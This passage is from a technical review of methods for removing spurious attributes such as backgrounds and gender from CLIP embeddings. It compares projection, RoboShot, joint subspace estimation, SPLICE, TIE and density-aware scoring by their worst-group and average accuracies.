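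| Prompt for the person's gender | 68.33% | 93.76% |
| Photograph of a bald person of the same gender | 83.88% | 87.60% |

Projection with the meaningless string gave about two thirds as much gain as projection with the correct gender prompt. The classifier got 85 of 180 blond men right without projection, 111 with the string and 123 with the gender prompt. With the ResNet version, the string gave a larger share of the gender prompt's gain.

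The likely explanation is that projection shifted the scores relative to the cut-off. All photographs have some similarity to almost any text, so removing a text vector moves all their scores in roughly the same direction. Few people in CelebA are blond, and a classifier trained on it rarely predicts "blond" in doubtful cases. A small shift towards "blond" therefore corrects the predictions for many blond men but misclassifies some dark-haired people, which would also explain the slight fall in average accuracy.

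When Dai and Joshi tested brown hair, however, projecting out an unrelated bird photograph lowered accuracy in the minority group from 76.84% to 70.44%.

The photographs of bald people had a stronger effect because they contain nearly everything in a portrait except hair. They also lowered average accuracy by seven points. Dai and Joshi's reweighted classifier did better on both measures without any projection, so the embeddings still contained hair information that the frozen classifier couldn't use after the projection.

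Without such a control, a rise in worst-group accuracy doesn't show that a projection removed the intended attribute. Chuang and colleagues don't report one, so some of their gains could also come from shifted scores.

### Contrast directions from a language model

Adila and colleagues developed RoboShot, which removes contrast directions and strengthens directions for useful features. They also tested the removal step alone. ChatGPT suggested the attributes they used.

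| Encoder and dataset | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 27.9% → 50.4% | 80.7% → 82.0% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 27.3% → 35.8% | 88.7% → 82.7% |
| ViT-B/32, CelebA | 72.7% → 81.5% | 80.1% → 85.2% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 74.3% → 82.8% | 80.6% → 85.9% |
| BiomedCLIP, chest X-rays | 28.9% → 41.8% | 55.3% → 55.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in all five cases, and average accuracy rose in four. Removal made little difference on PACS, a dataset of objects in photographs, drawings and paintings.

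The CelebA results contrast with those of Chuang and colleagues, whose plain projection didn't help the same type of encoder. One likely reason is that projecting out whole prompts, rather than the contrasts between them, also removes what the prompts have in common. The two studies also used different class prompts and may have removed different attributes, so comparing them doesn't isolate this cause.

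The exception is Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. If the average counts all test images equally, the worst group gained about 55 correct answers and the other groups lost about 400. Removing the background shouldn't cause a net loss like this, because the background is helpful as often as it is misleading. The contrasts may have contained some bird information, or the projection may have shifted the balance between the two classes.

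The result also depends on which language model generates the attribute phrases. For the full method on ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 54.4% using phrases from ChatGPT but between 32.4% and 39.9% using phrases from three weaker language models.

### Removing learned concepts

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) learned 50 directions from the image embeddings of a ViT-B/32 encoder and used text only to label them.

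They first used singular value decomposition to find the 50 perpendicular directions that capture most of the variation in the embeddings. Each of these directions usually mixes several themes, so they then rotated the directions with a method called Varimax. Varimax looks for the rotation in which each image has large values on a few directions and values near zero on the rest. After the rotation, many directions corresponded to recognizable things, such as butterflies on flowers.

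To find which directions represent the background in Waterbirds, they compared each direction with descriptions that paired a type of bird with a type of background. They classified a direction as spurious if its best-matching descriptions had the same background but different birds. They then set each image's values on the spurious directions to zero and rebuilt the embedding from the remaining directions.

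| Waterbirds embeddings | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1% | 84.8% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 directions | 39.0% | 85.5% |
| Rebuilt without the spurious directions | 60.7% | 89.6% |

In the middle row, reducing the 512-dimensional embedding to 50 directions raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.9 points, so nearly all of the 22.6-point gain came from dropping the background directions. Average accuracy also rose, which suggests that dropping them did little damage to bird information. However, the study didn't test removing an equal number of other directions, so a shift in the scores could still explain part of the gain.

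The method forces the directions to be perpendicular, so the experiment can't show whether CLIP itself represents birds and backgrounds in perpendicular directions. The proof that Varimax finds the true concepts also assumes that their strengths vary independently from image to image, but those of birds and backgrounds don't in the Waterbirds training set. Still, the method never fits a direction to the skewed labels, which avoids the most direct source of contamination.

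Results on other datasets were mixed. On iWildCam, a set of automatic-camera photographs of 182 animal species, removing location directions raised accuracy from 6.2% to 18.8%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (74.2% to 75.1%). The spurious attribute in that test was eyeglasses, so the result doesn't show whether hair color and gender can be separated.

### How removing one attribute affects others

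Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, directly measured how much removing one attribute damages others. They used FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by race (seven groups), gender (two) and age (nine). They removed one attribute from ViT-B/32 image embeddings by iterative null-space projection, the method Kumar and colleagues tested, and then trained new linear classifiers for all three attributes.

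Guessing would give about 14% for race, 50% for gender and 11% for age.

| Directions removed | Race accuracy | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| 5 for race | 27.5% | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| 10 for race | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| 5 for gender | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| 10 for gender | 71.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 5 for age | 69.6% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 for age | 30.8% | 55.5% | 29.6% |

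Removing five directions greatly reduced accuracy for the target attribute and changed accuracy for the others by less than two points. Removing ten gender directions also barely reduced accuracy for race and age, but removing ten race or age directions seriously reduced accuracy for the other attributes.

These losses can't come from a shifted cut-off, because the classifiers were new. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the later directions are more entangled with other attributes. But removing the second five age directions lowered age accuracy by only 0.4 points, and lowered race and gender accuracy by more than 38 points each, so by this measure they were hardly age directions. With most of the age information gone, the later classifiers had apparently learned other features of the face. Kumar and colleagues had warned that repeated projection can fail in this way.

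Based on the table, a practical rule is to stop removing directions when accuracy for the intended attribute stops falling. For age, that would have meant stopping after about five directions, before removal damaged accuracy for race and gender.

Removing a single direction had little effect even on accuracy for the intended attribute, gender, which was still 92.9%. Race and age accuracy didn't fall. Removing one contrast direction may therefore be enough to correct a frozen zero-shot classifier, but it leaves nearly all the information about the attribute in the embedding.

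The same paper tested an earlier method that replaces 100 of the 512 coordinates with neutral values. This lowered accuracy for the intended attribute by less than one point. Zhao and colleagues also found that the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting gender included 37 of the 100 most useful for race, which they call entanglement. But two directions can share coordinates without overlapping. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two coordinates and are perpendicular.

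In a zero-shot test, Zhao and colleagues classified photographs of people into 52 occupations after removing five directions. Accuracy fell from 51.9% to 50.2% with a ResNet-50 encoder and from 52.2% to 51.0% with ViT-B/32. They then added the same constant vector back to every embedding. On the image side, this only shifts each occupation's scores by a fixed amount, so it can't restore lost information about individual images. Accuracy still rose to 51.4% and 51.3%. The differences are small compared with the sampling error, but they suggest part of the loss came from shifted scores.

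### When the request names the attribute

Gender is spurious in a search for "a doctor" but not in a search for "a female doctor". A projection applied to every prompt removes gender from both.

Hirota and colleagues measured the effects of projection in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator that uses a CLIP text encoder. They used prompts with various occupations, generated 100 images for each prompt, and had people label the gender of the person in each image. Without projection, the gender always matched the prompt. After they projected gender out of the text embedding, it matched in only 58% of the images for "female" prompts and 79% for "male" prompts.

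The projection didn't erase gender completely. Men appeared in 42% of the images from "female" prompts and 79% of those from "male" prompts, whereas complete erasure should have made the two shares equal. For prompts that didn't specify gender, the projection reduced imbalance only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.47 on a scale where 0 means equal numbers of men and women and 0.71 means only one gender.

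Projection caused similar problems in image search. Hirota and colleagues searched FairFace for neutral descriptions and measured how far the largest group exceeded an equal share of the top 1,000 results. Projecting out gender reduced gender imbalance for adjectives such as "clever" and activities such as "cooking", but for occupations the typical share of the more common gender rose slightly, from about 70% to 73%. Projecting out race instead raised the share of the most common racial group in occupation searches from about 1.8 to 2.1 times an equal share.

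For image generation, Chuang and colleagues left out plain projection and used only the calibration step, with λ = 500, because they wanted to balance gender rather than eliminate it. This reduced the average distance between prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" from 0.56 to 0.14.

A better estimate of the gender direction wouldn't solve the problem with the prompt "a female doctor", because a more exact projection would erase more of the gender the user asked for. The method would have to distinguish prompts that state a gender from prompts that don't.

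## Editing methods designed to spare the class feature

Plain projection uses only the attribute to decide what to remove, so it can also remove information about the class. Newer methods also use information about the class, each image's attribute, or both. On CLIP, the largest gains come from methods that use the true background of every test image or labelled examples of every group. Without such labels, the advantage over projection is smaller, and rewording a prompt can reverse it.

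### Fitting the class and attribute directions together

Holstege and colleagues designed joint subspace estimation for data with correlated class and attribute labels. The method fits two logistic regressions to the same embeddings, one for the class and one for the attribute, and constrains their weight vectors to be perpendicular. On Waterbirds, the bird regression uses the direction that best predicts birds, and the background regression is limited to directions perpendicular to it.

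Birds and backgrounds each take up several dimensions, and the first background vector may still contain some bird information, so the method needs more than one pair of vectors and finds them with two nested loops. The inner loop projects out the bird vector it has just found, refits both regressions on what remains, and repeats until it finds no more bird vectors. The latest background vector is then perpendicular to all the bird vectors found. The outer loop puts the bird vectors back, projects out the background vector, and runs the inner loop again.

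Two tests determine when to stop. A vector counts as a background vector only if the embeddings' coordinates along it predict the background better than a constant guess does and better than they predict the bird. The second test prevents the method from removing information about the bird once most of the background is gone, which can happen with iterative null-space projection because it uses only the first test.

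Holstege and colleagues used ResNet-50 rather than CLIP for their image experiments, and fine-tuned it on each dataset. They varied the share of training images with the usual pairing of class and attribute, removed the attribute, refitted a linear classifier and tested it on balanced groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, 50% usual | Waterbirds, 90% usual | CelebA, 50% usual | CelebA, 90% usual |
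|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.3% | 72.4% | 81.3% | 55.3% |
| Iterative null-space projection | 87.4% | 71.8% | 81.3% | 57.4% |
| LEACE | 87.6% | 61.1% | 82.5% | 59.6% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 87.6% | 87.8% | 80.9% | 74.4% |

With refitting, the LEACE row is a fair guide to plain projection along the difference of means, because both methods remove the same direction. When 90% of the images paired birds with their usual backgrounds, accuracy after LEACE was 61.1% for landbirds on land and 78.6% for waterbirds on water, but 91.1% for landbirds on water and 95.4% for waterbirds on land. The background's effect on classification was reversed, as expected from the algebra of guardedness with skewed labels.

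Joint estimation lost no accuracy on Waterbirds as the skew increased. So the embeddings still contained the bird information that the other methods damaged, and a better estimate was enough to preserve it. This supports the third view, at least for this network. On CelebA, accuracy fell by more than six points. Hair and gender may overlap more than birds and backgrounds do, but Holstege and colleagues suspect estimation noise, which grows with the correlation. In artificial data with perpendicular features, joint estimation needed larger samples when the correlation was high. Iterative null-space projection got worse with more data, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that the class predicts the attribute.

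### When the directions are not really perpendicular

Holstege and colleagues also tried artificial data in which the true directions were 75 degrees apart (κ = 0.26). Joint estimation returned two perpendicular vectors close to the true ones. It removed a little of the class and left a little of the attribute. It performed slightly worse than it did when the features were perpendicular, but still better than the other removal methods.

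In the simple model from the previous sections, if the two estimates share the error equally, each turns 7.5 degrees away from the other. Worst-group accuracy is then 81%, compared with 83% after removing the exact attribute direction. At κ = 0.5 the figures are 76% and 81%, and at κ = 0.9 they are 62% and 67%. Wrongly forcing the directions to be perpendicular lowers accuracy in this model by only 2 to 5 points, so we can't conclude from the good result on Waterbirds that the true directions were perpendicular.

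Joint estimation did worse than LEACE on one dataset, where the task was to detect contradictions between sentences and the spurious attribute was a pair of exclamation marks. When 90% of examples had the usual pairing of class and spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy was 63.4% with joint estimation and 67.6% with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the language model had made the two concepts overlap.

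The method needs a class label and an attribute label for every image used to fit it. It also gives up linear guardedness, because it deliberately keeps bird features that predict the background. That is a disadvantage for hiding someone's gender, but not for classifying birds correctly on any background.

### Keeping the class covariance

SPLICE, a later method by Holstege and colleagues, keeps linear guardedness and tries to limit the damage in another way. Let g_s be the covariance of the embeddings with the attribute label and g_c their covariance with the class label. SPLICE finds the matrix P that changes the embeddings least, on average, while satisfying two constraints:

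P g_s = 0 and P g_c = g_c

The first constraint, which is the only one in LEACE, makes the attribute linearly unpredictable. The second keeps the embeddings' covariance with the class unchanged. The solution is an oblique projection that whitens the embeddings, projects them along g_s onto a subspace containing g_c, and undoes the whitening.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents the background and the second represents the bird. Waterbirds and water backgrounds have positive values, the two classes are equally common, and the correlation between the class and background labels is 0.5. The attribute covariance then points along (1, 0.5) and the class covariance along (0.5, 1). The table compares SPLICE with an orthogonal projection that removes the same direction.

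| | Original | Orthogonal projection | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| Waterbird on land | (−1, 1) | (−0.6, 1.2) | (1, 2) |
| Average waterbird in the skewed data | (0.5, 1) | (−0.3, 0.6) | (0.5, 1) |

SPLICE leaves the average waterbird embedding unchanged, while the orthogonal projection shrinks its bird coordinate by 40%. But after either projection, a waterbird on land has three times the signal of a waterbird on water, because neither corrects the contaminated estimate.

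If g_c and g_s lie on the same line, no solution exists, because P would have to both erase and keep the same direction. With several classes or attribute values, no solution exists if the span of the class covariances and the span of the attribute covariances share any direction. Even when a solution exists, SPLICE can distort embeddings, as Holstege and colleagues acknowledge. At a label correlation of 0.9, it moves the waterbird on land in the example from (−1, 1) to (9, 10). When they used SPLICE to remove smiling from raw CelebA pixels and keep glasses, it darkened the area around the eyes of people who wore glasses and lightened it for people who didn't.

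The SPLICE experiments used language models and image pixels, but not CLIP. One task was to recognize professors from short biographies after removing gender. When 90% of the biographies had the usual pairing of gender and profession, orthogonal projection preserved 0.1% of the squared length of g_c, LEACE preserved 7%, and SPLICE preserved all of it. On the full dataset of 28 professions, where gender and profession are less strongly associated, SPLICE no longer had an advantage over LEACE. With a frozen classifier, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.4% after orthogonal projection and to 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLICE. After refitting the classifier, the three methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

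Keeping the covariance also doesn't guarantee that a model behaves as before. Holstege and colleagues removed gender stereotypes about professions from three Llama language models while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". They measured how strongly a profession's factual gender score changed the odds of "he" over "she". In Llama 2 7B, this effect fell from 15.7 to 5.9 after orthogonal projection and to 12.1 after LEACE, but rose to 24.3 after SPLICE. After SPLICE, the effect also rose in Llama 2 13B but fell in Llama 3 8B.

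SPLICE could do better than orthogonal projection in zero-shot CLIP because the classifier is frozen. But SPLICE needs images labeled with both class and attribute. Someone with enough of these images in all four groups could balance the groups first, which would address the contamination directly.

### Rotations and trained projections

Projection shortens an embedding, which strengthens its other associations. Gerych and colleagues identified this side effect and designed WRING to avoid it. WRING rotates the part of the embedding that lies in the attribute subspace, instead of deleting it, until that part is equally close to every attribute value. For gender, it would end up halfway between "male" and "female". The embedding keeps its length, so its cosines with directions outside the subspace stay the same.

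This requires a subspace that contains such a halfway direction. The single contrast "male" minus "female" doesn't have one, because the only point on that line equally close to both is zero. Rotation also discards the same information as projection, so if the class direction overlaps with the attribute subspace, or the subspace contains some of the class by mistake, both methods remove that part of the class signal. The method therefore fits best with the second view, in which different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces and the main problem is what happens to everything else.

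PRISM (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe scenes in which a class appears in its typical context. It then trains a projection with a contrastive loss to reduce the influence of the context while keeping images and text aligned. This requires no labelled images, but the projection can only address associations that the language model describes.

Dual-branch cross-projection, a method from 2026, is based on the argument that spurious features still carry class information. This is true in two ways. First, water predicts waterbirds in skewed data, but relying on that correlation causes errors on unusual backgrounds. Second, if the directions c and s overlap, the component along s contains some of the bird's signal, which would be worth keeping.

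A linear classifier can't use the bird signal along s without also responding to the background. The classifier c − κs ignores the background. Adding a small positive weight ε on s raises its response to the bird by εκ and to the background by ε, which is always more. A small negative weight makes it respond to the background with the opposite sign, and lowers its response to the bird if κ is positive. The bird signal along s becomes usable only if there is another way to tell which background the image has.

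### Shifting images by background

Translation uses exactly that information. Lu and colleagues call their version TIE. For each background, it embeds a prompt such as "a photo with a water background" and rescales the result to length one, giving a vector v_a. It then computes λ_a, the average inner product between v_a and the images with that background, and replaces each of these images x by

x − λ_a v_a

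A second version, TIE*, needs no background labels. It assigns each image to the background prompt with the higher similarity and then applies the same shift.

Lu and colleagues prove that, under their model of independent bird and background coordinates, a shift equal to the negative of the average background component maximizes the sum of the four group accuracies for a frozen classifier. That sum depends on the shift only through its inner product with the classifier's weights, so many other shifts would do equally well.

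For a frozen zero-shot classifier, TIE's shift adds a constant to each class score, and the constant depends only on the background. With two classes, this is equivalent to using one cut-off for images with land backgrounds and another for images with water backgrounds. TIE can't correct for differences within a background, such as how much of the picture the water fills.

With true background labels, using a separate cut-off for each background can work at any overlap. In the simple model with κ = 0.9, projecting out the exact background direction leaves worst-group accuracy at 67%. Subtracting the exact average shift instead leaves y·c plus noise, so a classifier that uses c is 84% accurate in every group, the same as at κ = 0. TIE's success with true labels is therefore not evidence that CLIP encodes birds and backgrounds separately.

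Translation can also be less sensitive than projection to a contaminated background vector. Lu and colleagues conclude this from the Gaussian model, where projection does better only when α is close to zero. In practice, the result depends on the images used to compute λ_a. The table gives worst-group accuracy for perpendicular features, correct background labels and class prompts with twice as much bird as background. Without editing, this accuracy is 67%.

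| Contamination α | Projection | Translation, λ_a from balanced classes | Translation, λ_a from skewed data (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 73% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 74% | 54% |

At α = 0, projection is slightly better than translation because it also removes the variation within each background. With contamination, translation is clearly better only if λ_a weights both classes equally. In a skewed sample, the average inner product includes some of the bird feature, so the shift is too large.

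Weighting the classes equally would require class labels, so Lu and colleagues checked whether the weighting mattered on Waterbirds. They compared the inner products with v_a for landbirds and waterbirds on the same background and found no significant difference with a ViT-B encoder (p = 0.78) or a ViT-L encoder (p = 0.40). They conclude that the averages are equal, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that. Still, if they used the test set, which has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, they would usually have detected a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation.

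This small check is some of the paper's better evidence for the second view. It indicates that a background prompt is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the two kinds of bird in the image embeddings. This fits the made-up caption statistics, where background prompts contained hardly any bird content. The check covers only one pair of classes and doesn't test whether the class prompts are free of background content.

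### What wrong background labels cost

TIE requires the true background label of every image it classifies, which users rarely have. TIE* uses the model's guess of the background instead, so it shifts an image the wrong way when the guess is wrong. If the shift has the right size and a share e of the guesses is wrong, a fraction 2e of the background's average influence remains, or a fifth when 10% are wrong. The errors can also concentrate in the most vulnerable group. For example, the bird in an image of a waterbird on land may make the model more likely to guess a water background.

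On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with true labels and 61.6% with inferred ones. The first figure matches a group of 642 waterbirds and the second a group of 2,255 landbirds, so errors in the inferred labels apparently also changed which class had the lowest-scoring group. On CelebA the two results differed by less than three points, presumably because CLIP recognizes gender in portraits more reliably than the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

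A compromise is to label only some of the training images. Lu and colleagues trained a small network (ResNet-18) to recognize backgrounds and used its predictions in place of CLIP's. With 1,000 labelled images, worst-group accuracy for ViT-B/32 was almost as high as with true labels. This takes less work than labelling both class and attribute, because only the background needs a label.

### Adjusting scores by density

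The method in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't move the embeddings, despite its name. It collects a reference set of image embeddings for each group, such as landbirds on water, chosen so that their average is close to the group's average. For a new image, it measures how isolated the embedding is from each reference set by comparing the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor with its neighbors' distances to their own k-th nearest neighbors. If the resulting value, D, is well above 1, the image is unusual for that group.

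The method also computes the image's cosine with a prompt for each group, such as "a photo of a landbird in water", and divides it by D^λ. It predicts the class with the highest adjusted score, while also considering each class's average over backgrounds. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that this corrects cosine similarity for the uneven spread of CLIP embeddings. Their proof assumes that log D tracks the group's negative log probability density, up to a bounded error.

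The paper describes the method as zero-shot, but it needs class labels for its reference images. It uses 128 reference images per group on CelebA and 56 per group on Waterbirds, where the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. A variant marked with an asterisk infers the backgrounds of the reference images but still needs their class labels. Neither version needs labels for the image it classifies.

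On Waterbirds, where λ is 10 in the main version, the reference images probably affect the predictions more than the text prompts do. At that setting, raising D by 1% lowers a score by about 10%, which is more than the 8% difference between two competing prompts with cosines of 0.25 and 0.23. The method is therefore close to a nearest-neighbor classifier trained on balanced groups. Its success shows that nearby images in the embedding space tend to show the same kind of bird, but not that any single direction separates birds from backgrounds.

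### Results with the same encoders and class prompts

Lu and colleagues compared TIE with calibrated projection and with RoboShot, including its strengthening step. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used the same encoders and class prompts. Each cell of the table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. Neither study includes plain projection, so calibrated projection and RoboShot are the closest comparison.

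| Method | Labels used | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 41.4%, 68.5% | 31.9%, 83.7% | 78.9%, 84.3% | 73.4%, 81.2% |
| Calibrated projection | none | 55.0%, 69.2% | 58.6%, 86.3% | 77.9%, 82.3% | 77.7%, 81.4% |
| RoboShot | none | 54.4%, 71.9% | 45.2%, 64.4% | 80.5%, 84.8% | 82.6%, 85.5% |
| TIE | attribute of each test image | 71.4%, 79.8% | 78.8%, 84.1% | 82.6%, 85.1% | 84.6%, 86.2% |
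| TIE* | none | 61.2%, 76.9% | 61.6%, 79.0% | 82.6%, 85.1% | 82.0%, 84.3% |
| Density-aware | class and attribute of reference images | 75.1%, 80.4% | 83.3%, 89.6% | 78.5%, 87.1% | 84.9%, 86.5% |
| Density-aware* | class of reference images | 64.0%, 82.3% | 79.8%, 87.9% | 78.5%, 87.1% | 84.9%, 86.5% |

On Waterbirds, the methods that use labels clearly outperform those that don't. Among the three edits without labels, TIE* has the highest worst-group accuracy, but with ViT-L/14 its average accuracy is seven points below that of calibrated projection. On CelebA the differences are much smaller, and with ViT-B/32, density-aware scoring is no better in the worst group than no edit.

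The ranking of the label-free methods depends on how the background prompts are worded. Lu and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test for ViT-B/32 with two other prompt templates. With only the background's name as the prompt, calibrated projection beat TIE* by 64.1% to 56.1%. With "A photo with a spurious feature" before the name, they scored almost the same, at 67.1% and 67.6%. TIE with true labels stayed between 69.6% and 71.4% across all three templates. Prompt wording matters much less when it determines only the size and direction of the shift, and not which images receive it.

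With a ResNet-50 encoder, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.4% without an edit, 53.0% with TIE, 34.1% with TIE* and 64.8% with calibrated projection. Lu and colleagues suggest that the text and image directions for the background are poorly aligned in this model. Density-aware scoring, which takes its density term from images, reached 75.1%. If their explanation is right, the ResNet-50 result reflects a failure to find the background direction from text, and the image embeddings themselves separate the birds well enough.

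ALIGN shows the same contrast. Projecting out contrast directions had lowered its worst-group accuracy. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, RoboShot and calibrated projection also lowered it, from 47.5% to 41.0% and 28.4% respectively. TIE raised it to 56.1% with almost no change in average accuracy. Density-aware scoring reached 73.4%, or 63.7% when it inferred the backgrounds of its reference images. ALIGN's image embeddings therefore contain much more usable information about birds than its prompts can extract. The first view may be right that the prompts mix class and context, but for these images the mixture isn't an inherent limit of the image encoder.

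Results outside Waterbirds and CelebA also depend on how easily the model can infer the attribute. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of site, with the world region as the attribute. Density-aware scoring raised accuracy in the worst region from 18.1% to 27.8% when the reference images had true region labels, but only to 18.6% when those labels were inferred. On skin photographs with colored patches as the attribute, inferred labels worked almost as well as true ones. TIE, which uses true labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 65.9%, and TIE*, which infers them, raised it to 61.1%. Calibrated projection lowered it to 21.4%.
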